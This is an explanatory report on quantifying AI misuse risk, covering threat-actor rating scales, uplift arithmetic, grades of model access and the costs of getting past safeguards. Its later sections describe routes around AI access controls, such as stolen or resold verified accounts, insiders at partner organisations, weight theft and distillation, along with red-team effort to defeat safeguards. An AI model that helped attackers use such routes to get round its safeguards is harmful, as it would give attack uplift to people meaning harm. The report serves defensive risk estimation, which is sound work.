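# Estimating AI misuse risk from what attackers can do and what they can reach

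## What an estimate of misuse risk contains

AI misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use an AI model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into a company's network, defrauding people or helping to build a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models test for dangerous abilities before release. California and New York also require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, those that could help kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Applying a limit set in deaths or dollars requires an estimate in the same units, which a test of a model's abilities does not provide.

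*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its magnitude. Both depend on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model. Harm often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. So an estimate has to begin with the people who might do the harm.

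### Actors, access and uplift

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. The *threat actor* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives several definitions, the plainest being "an individual or a group posing a threat". Another covers any source of risk that can have a harmful impact, but the word "deliberately" in the definition used here excludes accidents such as a burst water main. Threat actors range from bored students to military hacking units, so estimators sort them into tiers by capability, from novices to leading states.

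Capability is what an actor can do with its own skill, people, money, tools and time. Intent is whether the actor wants to cause a given harm, and how strongly. Actors often have one without the other. A bank's security engineers could probably rob another bank but don't want to, and many people with a grudge would not know how to act on it.

An actor needs access to both a model and a target. Model access means which AI models the actor can use, and which safeguards (refusals, filters, account bans) are in force. It ranges from a restricted online interface, usually called an API, to possession of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who holds the weights can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. Target access means what the actor can already reach, whether the target itself or the materials and equipment that an attack needs. For some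 harms, target access matters more than the model does. The AI Safety Institute notes that controls on physical materials may do more to determine the real-world risk.

The baseline is the success or harm to expect if actors had no useful AI help. Uplift is the change in an actor's performance that access to an AI model causes, and marginal risk is the expected harm that AI adds to the baseline. Both depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The AI Safety Institute advises developers to compare a new model with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. That comparison suits a developer deciding about one release, but ten models in a row could each pass by adding only a little risk while the total rose far above the level in a world without AI.

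Even a baseline without AI can be hard to estimate. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues adopt an early 2026 estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. That figure understates actual losses because many victims never file a complaint, and using it as the global baseline would put the starting point at about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate.

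### Threat as capability times intent

Defence analysts were combining capability with intent long before AI was a concern. Helen Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces their adage "threat = capability × intent" to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer. Singer's more careful version was "threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent". It describes what a government believes about a rival's capability and intent, and both beliefs may be wrong.

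Greenhough calls this a quasi-formula, which is fair because neither term has a unit. Multiplying the terms does imply that the threat vanishes if either one falls to zero. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. In Greenhough's account, the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

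Capability is usually easier to observe than intent. Satellites can photograph missiles, and an army takes years to build. Intent is known to a few people, who may have reasons to lie about it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain and the United States had judged their adversaries. She argues that information about intentions is ambiguous and possibly deceptive, and that intelligence organisations prioritise data on an adversary's military inventory and use it to predict the adversary's intentions. Herbert Lin adds in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012) that intent can change faster than capability, so a sound judgement of intent becomes outdated sooner.

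Lin mainly discusses, however, how much of this advantage disappears with software. A cyberweapon has no assembly line to photograph and costs nothing to copy. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, even though a defective random number generator slowed its spread. Only someone who read the code could have known that a repaired version would spread faster. Counting an adversary's hackers also helps little, because the skill of the best few matters more than the total number. Lin warns that analysts with so little evidence tend to assume the worst. AI probably makes the problem harder, because capability is easiest to judge when it takes a long time to build, and an attacker can rent a capable model immediately.

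### The basic equation

Singer's product has no place for how often attacks happen or what they cost. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, supply both. They break the risk of each attack scenario into four factors, and if one adds up the results over tiers of actors, the basic equation is:

> Expected annual harm = the sum, over all actor tiers, of (number of actors) × (attempts per actor per year) × (chance of success per attempt) × (harm per success)

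An estimator calculates the marginal risk by working out the equation with and without AI and subtracting. Anterola and colleagues use a shorter form that replaces actors times attempts with the yearly volume of attacks. Keeping actors and attempts separate is useful because AI might lead new people to attack without making existing attackers faster, or the reverse.

Capability, intent and access each affect the equation's terms, though none of them is named in it. Intent determines how many actors try and how often. Capability mostly determines the chance of success, and it also limits how valuable a victim an actor can attack. Access to the target raises the chance of success. Access to the model determines how much of AI's help a given tier of actors gets. Anterola and colleagues represent model access with one multiplier on the AI-enabled harm, which they set at 1 for a model on a public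 API. Restricted release puts the multiplier below 1, and open weights can push it above 1. They call the single multiplier a simplifying assumption, and it is a strong one, because vetting that stops every novice may not stop a state.

AI can change any of the four factors.

AI can raise the number of actors by bringing an attack within reach of people who previously lacked the skill, and the number of attempts by doing work that used to take a person days. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out that the size of these effects depends on whether attackers adopt the tool as well as on the model's abilities, and that attackers motivated by money will adopt it if it cuts their costs substantially. In February 2025 they found that adoption was still low. By that December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) could cite cases in *Toward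 Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* where AI had meaningfully helped real attackers. They call an increase in the quantity of attacks "volume uplift".

In the same report, "efficacy uplift" means a better chance of success. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is the steps' chances multiplied together, and help with one step raises the overall chance only in proportion. Suppose an attack has three steps and an attacker manages each half the time. The attack then works one time in eight. A model that makes one step certain raises that to one in four, but most attempts still fail at one of the other two steps.

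Harm per success rises when attackers can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims, which Murray and colleagues call "target uplift". It also rises when attackers can extract more from the same victim, for instance by setting a ransom more cleverly. Anterola and colleagues hold harm per success fixed in their central cyber calculation, so their result doesn't include any help AI gives in picking richer victims.

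### Relative and absolute uplift

A small example with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. It has two tiers of attackers, novices and skilled groups, and AI changes only their chance of success.

| Tier | Actors | Attempts per actor | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, baseline | 10,000 | 5 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
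| Novices, with AI | 10,000 | 5 | 0.3% | $50,000 | $7.5 million |
| Skilled groups, baseline | 500 | 20 | 5% | $200,000 | $100 million |
| Skilled groups, with AI | 500 | 20 | 5.5% | $200,000 | $110 million |

The novices make 50,000 attempts a year and succeed 50 times. AI triples their success rate, which gives them 100 more successes and adds $5 million of harm. The skilled groups make 10,000 attempts and succeed 500 times. AI improves their rate by a tenth, from 5 percent to 5.5 percent, and the 50 extra successes add $10 million of harm. The marginal risk is $15 million, and two thirds of it comes from the skilled groups, even though AI raises their success rate proportionally less.

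Relative uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which is 3 for the novices and 1.1 for the skilled groups. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates, which is 0.2 percentage points for the novices and 0.5 for the skilled groups. The added harm is the absolute uplift multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm per success. Knowing that AI triples the novices' success rate therefore tells us very little about harm unless we also know the baseline. In this example, AI would have to raise the novices' success rate fivefold before they added as much harm as the skilled groups.

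Novices still matter, because AI could change more than their success rate. If the tool that triples that rate also doubles the number who try, their expected harm rises to $15 million, an increase of $12.5 million, and they overtake the skilled groups. If their number stays the same but AI lets them attack the $200,000 victims at the tripled rate, their expected harm rises to $30 million. Better odds might well attract more attackers, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they do not yet model that link. Their cyber work also doesn't settle which tier deserves the attention. Across nine attack scenarios, their models did not consistently show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the uplift.

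Expected harm is also an average, so it can hide whether the harm comes from many small incidents or a few enormous ones. The skilled groups in the table cause about $100 million of damage a year, in 500 incidents. An attack that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion has the same expected annual harm, but in most decades it wouldn't happen. Few people would treat the two risks alike. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates risks in which rare, enormous events make up much of the total harm, and they would model those separately.

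### The order of the work

Before any numbers, the estimator has to say which attack the estimate is about. The AI Safety Institute's term for this is a threat profile: who might misuse the model, for what task, in what way, and how harm would follow. Choosing the profiles is already a judgement. When Murray and colleagues combined standard lists of cyber actors, targets and types of attack, they got 560 combinations, and they built models for nine. The rest of the work then goes in this order:

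1. Rate the actors in each tier on skill, resources and commitment.
2. Rate their access to models, targets and materials.
3. Turn those ratings into a likelihood of attack and of success without AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Estimate the uplift, from intelligence about attackers, from trials in which people attempt tasks with and without a model, or from tests of the model alone.
5. Combine the factors across tiers, and carry the uncertainty in each of them through to the total.
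6. Compare the result with the attacks that have actually occurred.
7. Decide whether to release the model, to whom, and behind which safeguards.

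## Rating an attacker's skill, resources and commitment

Most estimators borrow a scale written for another purpose, such as deciding how well to defend a power grid, a chip factory or a military network. Five American scales, published between 2007 and 2024, show the main ways of rating an attacker. Their ratings are hard to compare because the scales measure different things, and all five are based on the assumption that an attacker's skill comes from people.

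### Scales built from attributes

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately, each from Very Low to Very High. Capability combines expertise, resources and opportunities. An adversary rated Low can barely support one successful attack, while one rated Very High can support several continuous, coordinated attacks. Targeting ranges from adversaries that may not pick anyone in particular to those that study one organisation's key employees and suppliers.

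The intent table grades the damage an adversary wants to do, from defacing a website to destroying an organisation's core business, rather than how badly the adversary wants to do it. The same descriptions also cover how much the adversary worries about detection, but this concern doesn't rise steadily with the intended damage. It peaks at High and weakens at Very High.

A Low rating corresponds to 5 to 20 on a 100-point scale, or 2 on a 10-point scale, and a High rating to 80 to 95, or 8. Moderate covers 21 to 79, so two adversaries of very different strength can both be rated Moderate. An adversary that scores 8 is also not four times as capable as one that scores 2, which is a problem for any formula that multiplies the scores.

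*Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) divides the description of an adversary into more parts. The team worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, and wanted to help electricity companies prepare for serious attackers even though much of what the government knew about those attackers was secret. With a shared scale, an intelligence agency could warn a company about a "Level 4" threat without naming anyone.

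The matrix has three attributes of commitment. Intensity is how much the group will risk for its goal, stealth is how well it keeps its plans and structure secret, and time is how long it can spend preparing. The three resource attributes are technical personnel, knowledge and access. Knowledge has separate ratings for computers and for physical systems. Access is the ability to get a member inside a restricted system. Level 1 is the most dangerous threat level.

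| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
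| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

The rows do not get steadily stronger in every column. For example, a Level 2 group knows less about computers than a Level 3 or Level 4 group. An actor that matches no row goes into the most similar one. Duggan and colleagues left money out because currencies change in value and a budget is hard to translate into capability. They treat funding, equipment and technology as "multipliers", which make an actor more effective without changing its level.

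*Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes 22 types of threat agent defined by Intel, the chip maker, including the Mobster, the Government Spy and the Untrained Employee. Each type combines eight attributes: intent, access, desired outcome, legal and ethical limits, resources, skill, objective and visibility. Intel built the library because its risk managers kept arguing over what words like "spy" and "hacker" meant. In one manufacturing project, the ready-made definitions cut the time for a risk assessment by an estimated 30 percent.

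Even so, Casey tells assessors to settle on the attributes before finding the character, since people read too much into names. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), in *Cyber Threat Metrics*, criticize labels such as "hacktivist" and "cyber terrorist" for the same reason. They reused Sandia's matrix to assess threats to US civilian agencies partly because numbered levels carry fewer preconceptions.

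### Scales that give one overall rank

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, published a simpler ranking in 2013. It has six tiers, based mainly on how an attacker gets vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone break into a system. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit flaws that are already public, and those in Tier I rely on tools other people wrote. Attackers in Tiers III and IV discover new flaws. Tiers V and VI are for states that can create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product before the customer receives it. A Tier VI state can also combine its hacking with the rest of its military and intelligence services.

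Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, created the newest of the five scales for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how AI developers can protect their models from theft. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and each covers attacks comparable to what a team of a given size could do with a given amount of time and money.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
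|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
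| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, and that a single scale simplifies these differences. Each level by definition includes the capacities of the levels below it. The names are only examples, and the description of the team overrides them.

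The levels apply to operations, so one actor can appear at several levels. A capable hacking group may run an OC3 operation against a company it has chosen carefully and an OC2 operation against a target it cares less about. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few of their operations reach OC5.

Later users often drop this distinction. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions but then refers to "adversaries at each OC level", with OC1 as the least capable class of adversary. The 2024 report is also inconsistent, since its feasibility scores refer to a single operation in one place and a single actor in another.

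A company choosing its defences can tolerate this confusion, because it has to prepare for the strongest operation it expects, whoever runs it. But the confusion can cause a very large error in an estimate that multiplies the number of actors by the number of attempts. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. An estimator who labelled the United States an "OC5 actor" would treat all 231 as operations costing up to $1 billion each, or up to $231 billion in total. The Defense Department's budget for cyber operations in 2020 was about $3.7 billion.

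### One ransomware group on five scales

A hypothetical group of ten experienced people makes its living from ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. They write their own ransomware, but they break in with stolen passwords and through flaws that are already public. They own servers and other attack infrastructure. They attack whichever mid-sized companies they find a way into, and will spend up to three months and $200,000 on a promising one. They hide their identities, and none is willing to go to prison.

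| Scale | Rating | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST capability | Moderate | Can support several attacks, with moderate expertise and resources |
| NIST intent | Very High | Sets out to halt the victim's core business |
| NIST targeting | Low | Takes targets of opportunity within a class of companies |
| Sandia's matrix | Level 5 of 8 | The most similar row |
| Defense Science Board | Tier II of VI | Own tools, known flaws |
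| Intel's library | Mobster, but with the resources of a "Team" | Extortion, disregard for the law, one small group |
| RAND | OC3 for a chosen victim, OC2 or lower for mass attacks | Ten professionals, months of work, under $1 million |

All five scales place the group above a lone amateur and below a state, but their ratings are otherwise hard to reconcile. NIST's scale gives the group the highest rating for intent, while Sandia's matrix rates its intensity Low because its members will not accept prison. The ratings differ because intent reflects how much damage the group wants to do and intensity reflects how much it will sacrifice, although readers could easily mistake both for measures of the will to attack.

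The Sandia rating also misrepresents the group's commitment. The group's profile is Low intensity, Medium stealth, weeks to months, tens of people, Medium cyber knowledge, Low physical knowledge and Medium access. Five of those seven entries match Level 5, more than match any other row. But Level 5 describes people of High intensity, which Duggan and colleagues define as accepting any consequence, including their own members' deaths. A utility told only that the group was Level 5 would wrongly expect that degree of commitment. The result is also fragile, because Levels 4 and 5 would have tied if the assessor had rated the group's cyber knowledge High.

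A conversion table could not simply equate OC3 with Level 5, because OC3 also includes a disgruntled senior employee acting alone. RAND included this employee because it judged that stopping such a person takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal gang. In Sandia's matrix, an employee like that, with moderate skill and determination, comes closest to Level 6, which has Low access even though access is what makes the employee dangerous. Money helps define every OC level but has no effect on a Sandia level. The NIST scale has no fixed quantities, so two assessors could reasonably disagree over whether ten professionals are Moderate or High.

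No single scale has displaced the others. In *Cyber Threat Modeling*, a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, Bodeau, McCollum and Fox (2018) found no existing framework sufficient for a programme to protect financial firms, so they extended one. An estimator with data on two scales does better to re-rate each attacker from the underlying facts than to convert the ratings.

### When skill comes without the rest

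A single tier is a convenient summary as long as an attacker's attributes come in familiar combinations, and the scales' designers relied on this. In Intel's library, a character with the resources of a large organisation has expert skills by definition. Duggan and colleagues intended the attributes to be independent, but they also list several connections between them. For example, they say that a group of one or a few people will not have High knowledge because it cannot run its own training and research. They add that such groups will not have High intensity because they are unlikely to sacrifice themselves, which seems doubtful for lone terrorists.

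The assumption about knowledge was sensible in 2007. Expertise took years to acquire, and anyone who could pay ten experts for several months probably also had good infrastructure and some patience. An analyst who knew one of these things about an attacker could make a fair guess at the others.

A strong AI model makes that guess much less reliable. For the price of a subscription, it can supply expert knowledge of software, do work that used to take several people, and finish in hours what would have taken a novice weeks. But it does not make its user more patient or more willing to risk prison, and it cannot provide an accomplice inside the target company or the legal protection of a state.

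A novice working alone with a model that can find new software flaws would jump from Tier I to Tier III on the Defense Science Board's main criterion. In Sandia's matrix, the novice's rating would not change, because knowledge there excludes expertise that a group finds or buys outside itself, a rule that Mateski and colleagues kept. Even if an assessor ignored the rule and rated the novice's cyber knowledge High, the other six entries would still match Level 8, the lowest level, so the novice's overall rating would not reflect the model.

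The OC level is harder to determine. RAND's definitions require only that an operation be comparable to the work of the team described; the team need not exist. The novice's operation might match ten professionals at writing code and a hobbyist at everything else. NIST's capability table has the same problem, because each description puts expertise, resources and opportunity in one sentence, with no instruction for rating an adversary who has a great deal of one and very little of the others.

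### Moving the actor or splitting the score

An estimator can re-tier such a novice, which means moving them to the tier that matches how they now perform. This is quick, and it lets the estimator use existing advice. RAND lists the security measures needed to stop each OC level, so a company worried about AI-assisted novices could build the defences listed for OC3.

Moving a novice up a tier also credits them with every other ability in that tier. RAND asked experts how feasible 38 methods of attack would be for someone trying to steal model weights from an average technology company. For finding and exploiting a single unknown flaw, the score rises from 1 at OC1, meaning at most a 20 percent chance of success, to 4 at OC3, meaning 60 to 80 percent. A good model could plausibly produce that improvement. But the score for bribery also rises from 1 to 4, and the score for direct physical access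 to sensitive systems rises from 1 to 3. An estimator who moves a novice to OC3 because of a model's coding ability therefore overstates the novice's ability to bribe people and gain physical access.

The alternative is to score each attribute separately and change only those that AI affects. The novice's cyber knowledge goes from Low to High and the work takes less time, while intensity, physical knowledge and the ability to place an insider stay the same. The estimator then checks this profile against the steps of a particular attack. If one step requires someone to enter a guarded building, the novice will probably fail at that step however good the code is. An estimator using a single tier would have missed this bottleneck, the step that most limits the chance of success.

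Scoring each attribute separately takes much more work. Sandia's matrix has eight rows, but its seven columns allow 3,888 combinations, few of which will have a track record from which to estimate a success rate. Casey reports that assessments of internal spies took days or weeks longer when assessors considered dozens of combinations of money and skill. Estimators can keep the job manageable by scoring only the attributes that matter for the attack in question. As a compromise, RAND suggests that defenders choose the level that fits best, then adjust the defences wherever the expected attacker differs from it.

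Re-tiering an attacker is often good enough for choosing defences. Overrating the attacker mostly costs money, and a company may welcome the extra safety margin. The error matters more in an estimate of marginal risk, because re-tiering mixes the change AI makes with attributes AI hasn't affected.

An estimator who sorts attackers into skill tiers can count the same AI uplift twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices succeed in 1 percent of their attempts without AI and experienced attackers in 10 percent. A trial finds that novices with a certain model also succeed 10 percent of the time, so the estimator moves them into the experienced tier. Other research finds that the model doubles the success rate of experienced attackers, and the estimator applies that to everyone in the tier. The estimated success rate for the novices is now 20 percent, although the trial measured 10, because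 the estimator counted the model's help both when moving them up a tier and when doubling their success rate.

If 1,000 such novices make ten attempts each, they succeed 100 times without AI and 1,000 times with it, a difference of 900. The double count gives 2,000 successes and a difference of 1,900, which more than doubles the estimated marginal risk. Using the experienced tier for the baseline as well would reduce the difference to 1,000, which is close to the correct 900 only by coincidence. The baseline would be ten times too high, and a model that made novices ten times as successful would appear only to double their success.

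The number of attempts and the value of the victims change with the tier, as well as the success rate. If experienced attackers make 20 attempts a year against victims worth $200,000, and novices make five against victims worth $50,000, then moving a novice to the experienced tier multiplies the expected harm by 16, even if the success rate stays the same. AI may change both the number of attempts and the value of the victims, but the estimator needs separate evidence for each.

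The simplest way to avoid counting AI's effects twice is to assign people to tiers by what they could do without AI, and to keep them in those tiers in both halves of the calculation. AI's effects then enter only through the four factors of the basic equation. Recent counts of skilled attackers need the same care, because they may include novices whom a model has already helped.

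## Estimating which models, targets and materials an attacker can reach

Two attackers in the same tier can have very different chances of success if one already has a login to the victim's network. They can also get very different help from AI if one uses a public chatbot that refuses harmful requests and the other has a model with no safeguards. An estimator therefore needs to rate target access and model access separately for each tier.

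### Access to the target

In a cyberattack, target access might be an insider's position or a foothold (a lasting presence inside the victim's network). For a biological or chemical weapon, it includes laboratory equipment and materials whose sale the law controls. Getting this access is often a large part of the work. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study of AI hacking by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, divides a cyberattack into seven stages. An outsider has to scout the target, get in and establish a foothold before reaching the point where a dishonest employee may start.

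Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers already inside a network reach their goal 10 percent of the time without AI and 40 percent of the time with it. For an employee with network access, the absolute uplift is 30 percentage points. An outsider who gets in only once in 50 attempts, with or without AI, goes from 0.2 percent to 0.8 percent, an uplift of 0.6 points. AI quadruples both success rates, but the employee's absolute uplift is 50 times as large.

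Many test results need the same multiplication. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, runs some of its cyber tests on simulated networks where the model starts with initial access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* includes one such test, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A score on this kind of test is the chance of success for an attacker who already has access to the network.

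AI can also raise the chance of getting in. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model, study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can also pay for entry. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy that includes access brokers, who sell ways into other people's networks.

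Physical access depends much less on the model. If a novice has expert instructions but no laboratory, the expected uplift stays close to zero until they can use one. A trained scientist with a well-equipped laboratory may need little help from a model.

### Grades of model access

Model access has at least six grades, and a developer can offer the same model at several grades at once. The table gives a rough judgement of who could plausibly get each grade. Good intelligence about a particular group could overturn any entry.

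| Grade | Novices | Criminal groups | Leading states | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing or a subscription, plus the effort of getting past the safeguards |
| Verified-user programme | Rarely | Some, through a front company or a member with a real security job | Yes | A credible identity that police could trace |
| Restricted release to partners | No | Rarely | Plausibly | Recruiting an insider at a partner, or breaking into one |
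| Downloadable weights | Yes, usually on rented computers | Yes | Yes | Computing time |
| Resold or stolen accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with less need | The price, and the risk of fraud or a sudden ban |
| Stolen weights | No | Rarely | Plausibly | Millions of dollars or more, plus the hardware to run the model |

Developers created verified-user programmes because safeguards that block attackers also block professional network defenders. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to extend its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and introduced a more permissive model for vetted users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By August, OpenAI had a newer model for them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and was dividing Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber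 defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Anthropic has a similar scheme. Since October 6, 2026, it has had three tiers and been open only to paying customers, according to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*. Applicants must identify themselves, describe their security work and attest to the security controls their tier requires. Individuals can get only the tier called Defense, so a lone attacker with a convincing story would gain less than a front company. Verification may not remove every safeguard. Under an earlier version of the rules, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, users could not unlock help with ransomware or mass data theft through the ordinary application.

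A restricted release gives fewer people access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, to a group of organisations, about 50 at first, under the name Project Glasswing. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June. An attacker who wants to use a model released this way has to reach it through one of the partners, so the estimator has to judge how well the least secure partner protects its staff accounts. The number of accounts matters too, because fifty organisations may have thousands of employees.

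A resold or stolen account has whatever permissions its owner had. An ordinary account lets an attacker hide their identity and replace a banned account, but the safeguards still apply. A verified defender's account is worth much more. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI requires individuals with access to its most cyber-focused models to turn on extra account security, presumably for this reason. Criminals trade in model accounts, so an estimator should not set the probability of an attacker reaching this grade of access to zero.

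Stealing a leading model's weights probably takes a state at OC4 or OC5, the two highest levels on RAND's scale. A cheaper way to copy a model is distillation, training a new model on the existing model's answers. A White House memo of April 2026 held that models copied this way do not match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, a predecessor of GLM-5.3.

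Attackers can get downloadable weights without stealing them or applying for access. They are also cheap to use. At developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which both have downloadable weights. GLM-5.2 got as far as the older Claude model, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

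### Averaging uplift over the grades

An estimator can combine these judgements into one figure for each tier:

> Expected uplift for a tier = the sum, over access grades, of (chance that an actor in the tier has that grade) × (uplift at that grade)

Each actor counts once, under the most useful grade they have, so the chances add up to 100 percent. Uplift at each grade is the improvement over the same tier without AI. A trial whose participants run into refusals measures uplift only at the safeguarded grade.

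The numbers below are invented. Without AI, novices succeed in 0.1 percent of attempts and skilled groups in 5 percent, as in the earlier example. Uplift is in percentage points. Nobody in either tier has partner access or a verified account of their own, so the table omits those grades.

| Best access | Novices: chance | Novices: uplift | Novices: product | Skilled groups: chance | Skilled groups: uplift | Skilled groups: product |
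|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful model | 30% | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| General release with safeguards | 50% | 0.10 | 0.050 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Downloadable weights | 18% | 0.30 | 0.054 | 45% | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Resold or stolen verified account | 2% | 0.50 | 0.010 | 15% | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Stolen weights of the best model | 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.114 | 100% | | 0.90 |

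AI raises the novices' success rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.21 percent, and the skilled groups' from 5 percent to 5.9 percent. Assuming that everyone had unrestricted use of the best model, as some published risk models do, would have put the uplift at 0.60 percentage points for novices and 2.5 for skilled groups, which is more than five times too high for novices and nearly three times too high for skilled groups.

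The table can also help judge a safeguard, if the estimator accounts for attackers switching to other models. Suppose the developer makes verified accounts impossible to steal or resell. The skilled groups in that row would turn to downloadable weights, where their uplift is 1.0. Their 15 percent share would then contribute 0.15 points instead of 0.30, so the tier's total would fall from 0.90 to 0.75, rather than to 0.60.

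The most active attackers probably also try hardest to get good access. If the 15 percent of skilled groups with stolen verified accounts make 40 percent of the tier's attempts, a simple average over groups will understate the harm. Where there is any evidence of how attempts are distributed, the chances of access should be based on shares of attempts instead of shares of actors.

### Safeguards as time, cost and risk of detection

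The uplift at a safeguarded grade depends on how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, so treating them as either working or broken would miss large differences between models. People can get past safeguards, and AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for some kinds of harmful request, getting past one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort as getting past those of a model released six months earlier.

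*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) converts the effort into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its setting. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

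The model needs the novices' chance of success after a given amount of time, and the amount of time they are willing to spend. It combines them as follows:

> Annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time novices will invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The difference between this figure with and without the safeguarded assistant is its marginal risk, which the paper calls uplift.

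Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by delaying the novice:

> *p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unsafeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

In this equation, *r* is the number of harmful requests, *Q* is how many the novice would make per day without obstruction, and *E*(*r*) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for all *r* requests. Progress that would have taken *r*/*Q* days now takes *E*(*r*) days longer. To estimate *E*(*r*), the developer pays a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and records how many requests the team gets past them over time.

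A simplified case, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Each year 100 novices make an attempt. Each needs 300 answers from a model and makes ten requests a day, so the work takes 30 days without safeguards. Finishing it gives a 4 percent chance of success, and stopping early gives none. Forty of the 100 would work for 30 days, so we expect 1.6 successes a year. If safeguards add 60 days, only five would finish, and expected successes fall to 0.2. Without any AI, the work takes 180 days and one person finishes, for 0.04 expected successes. The safeguards therefore cut the model's uplift over having no AI from 1.56 successes a year to 0.16, about 90 percent, even though they don't stop anyone willing to work the full 90 days.

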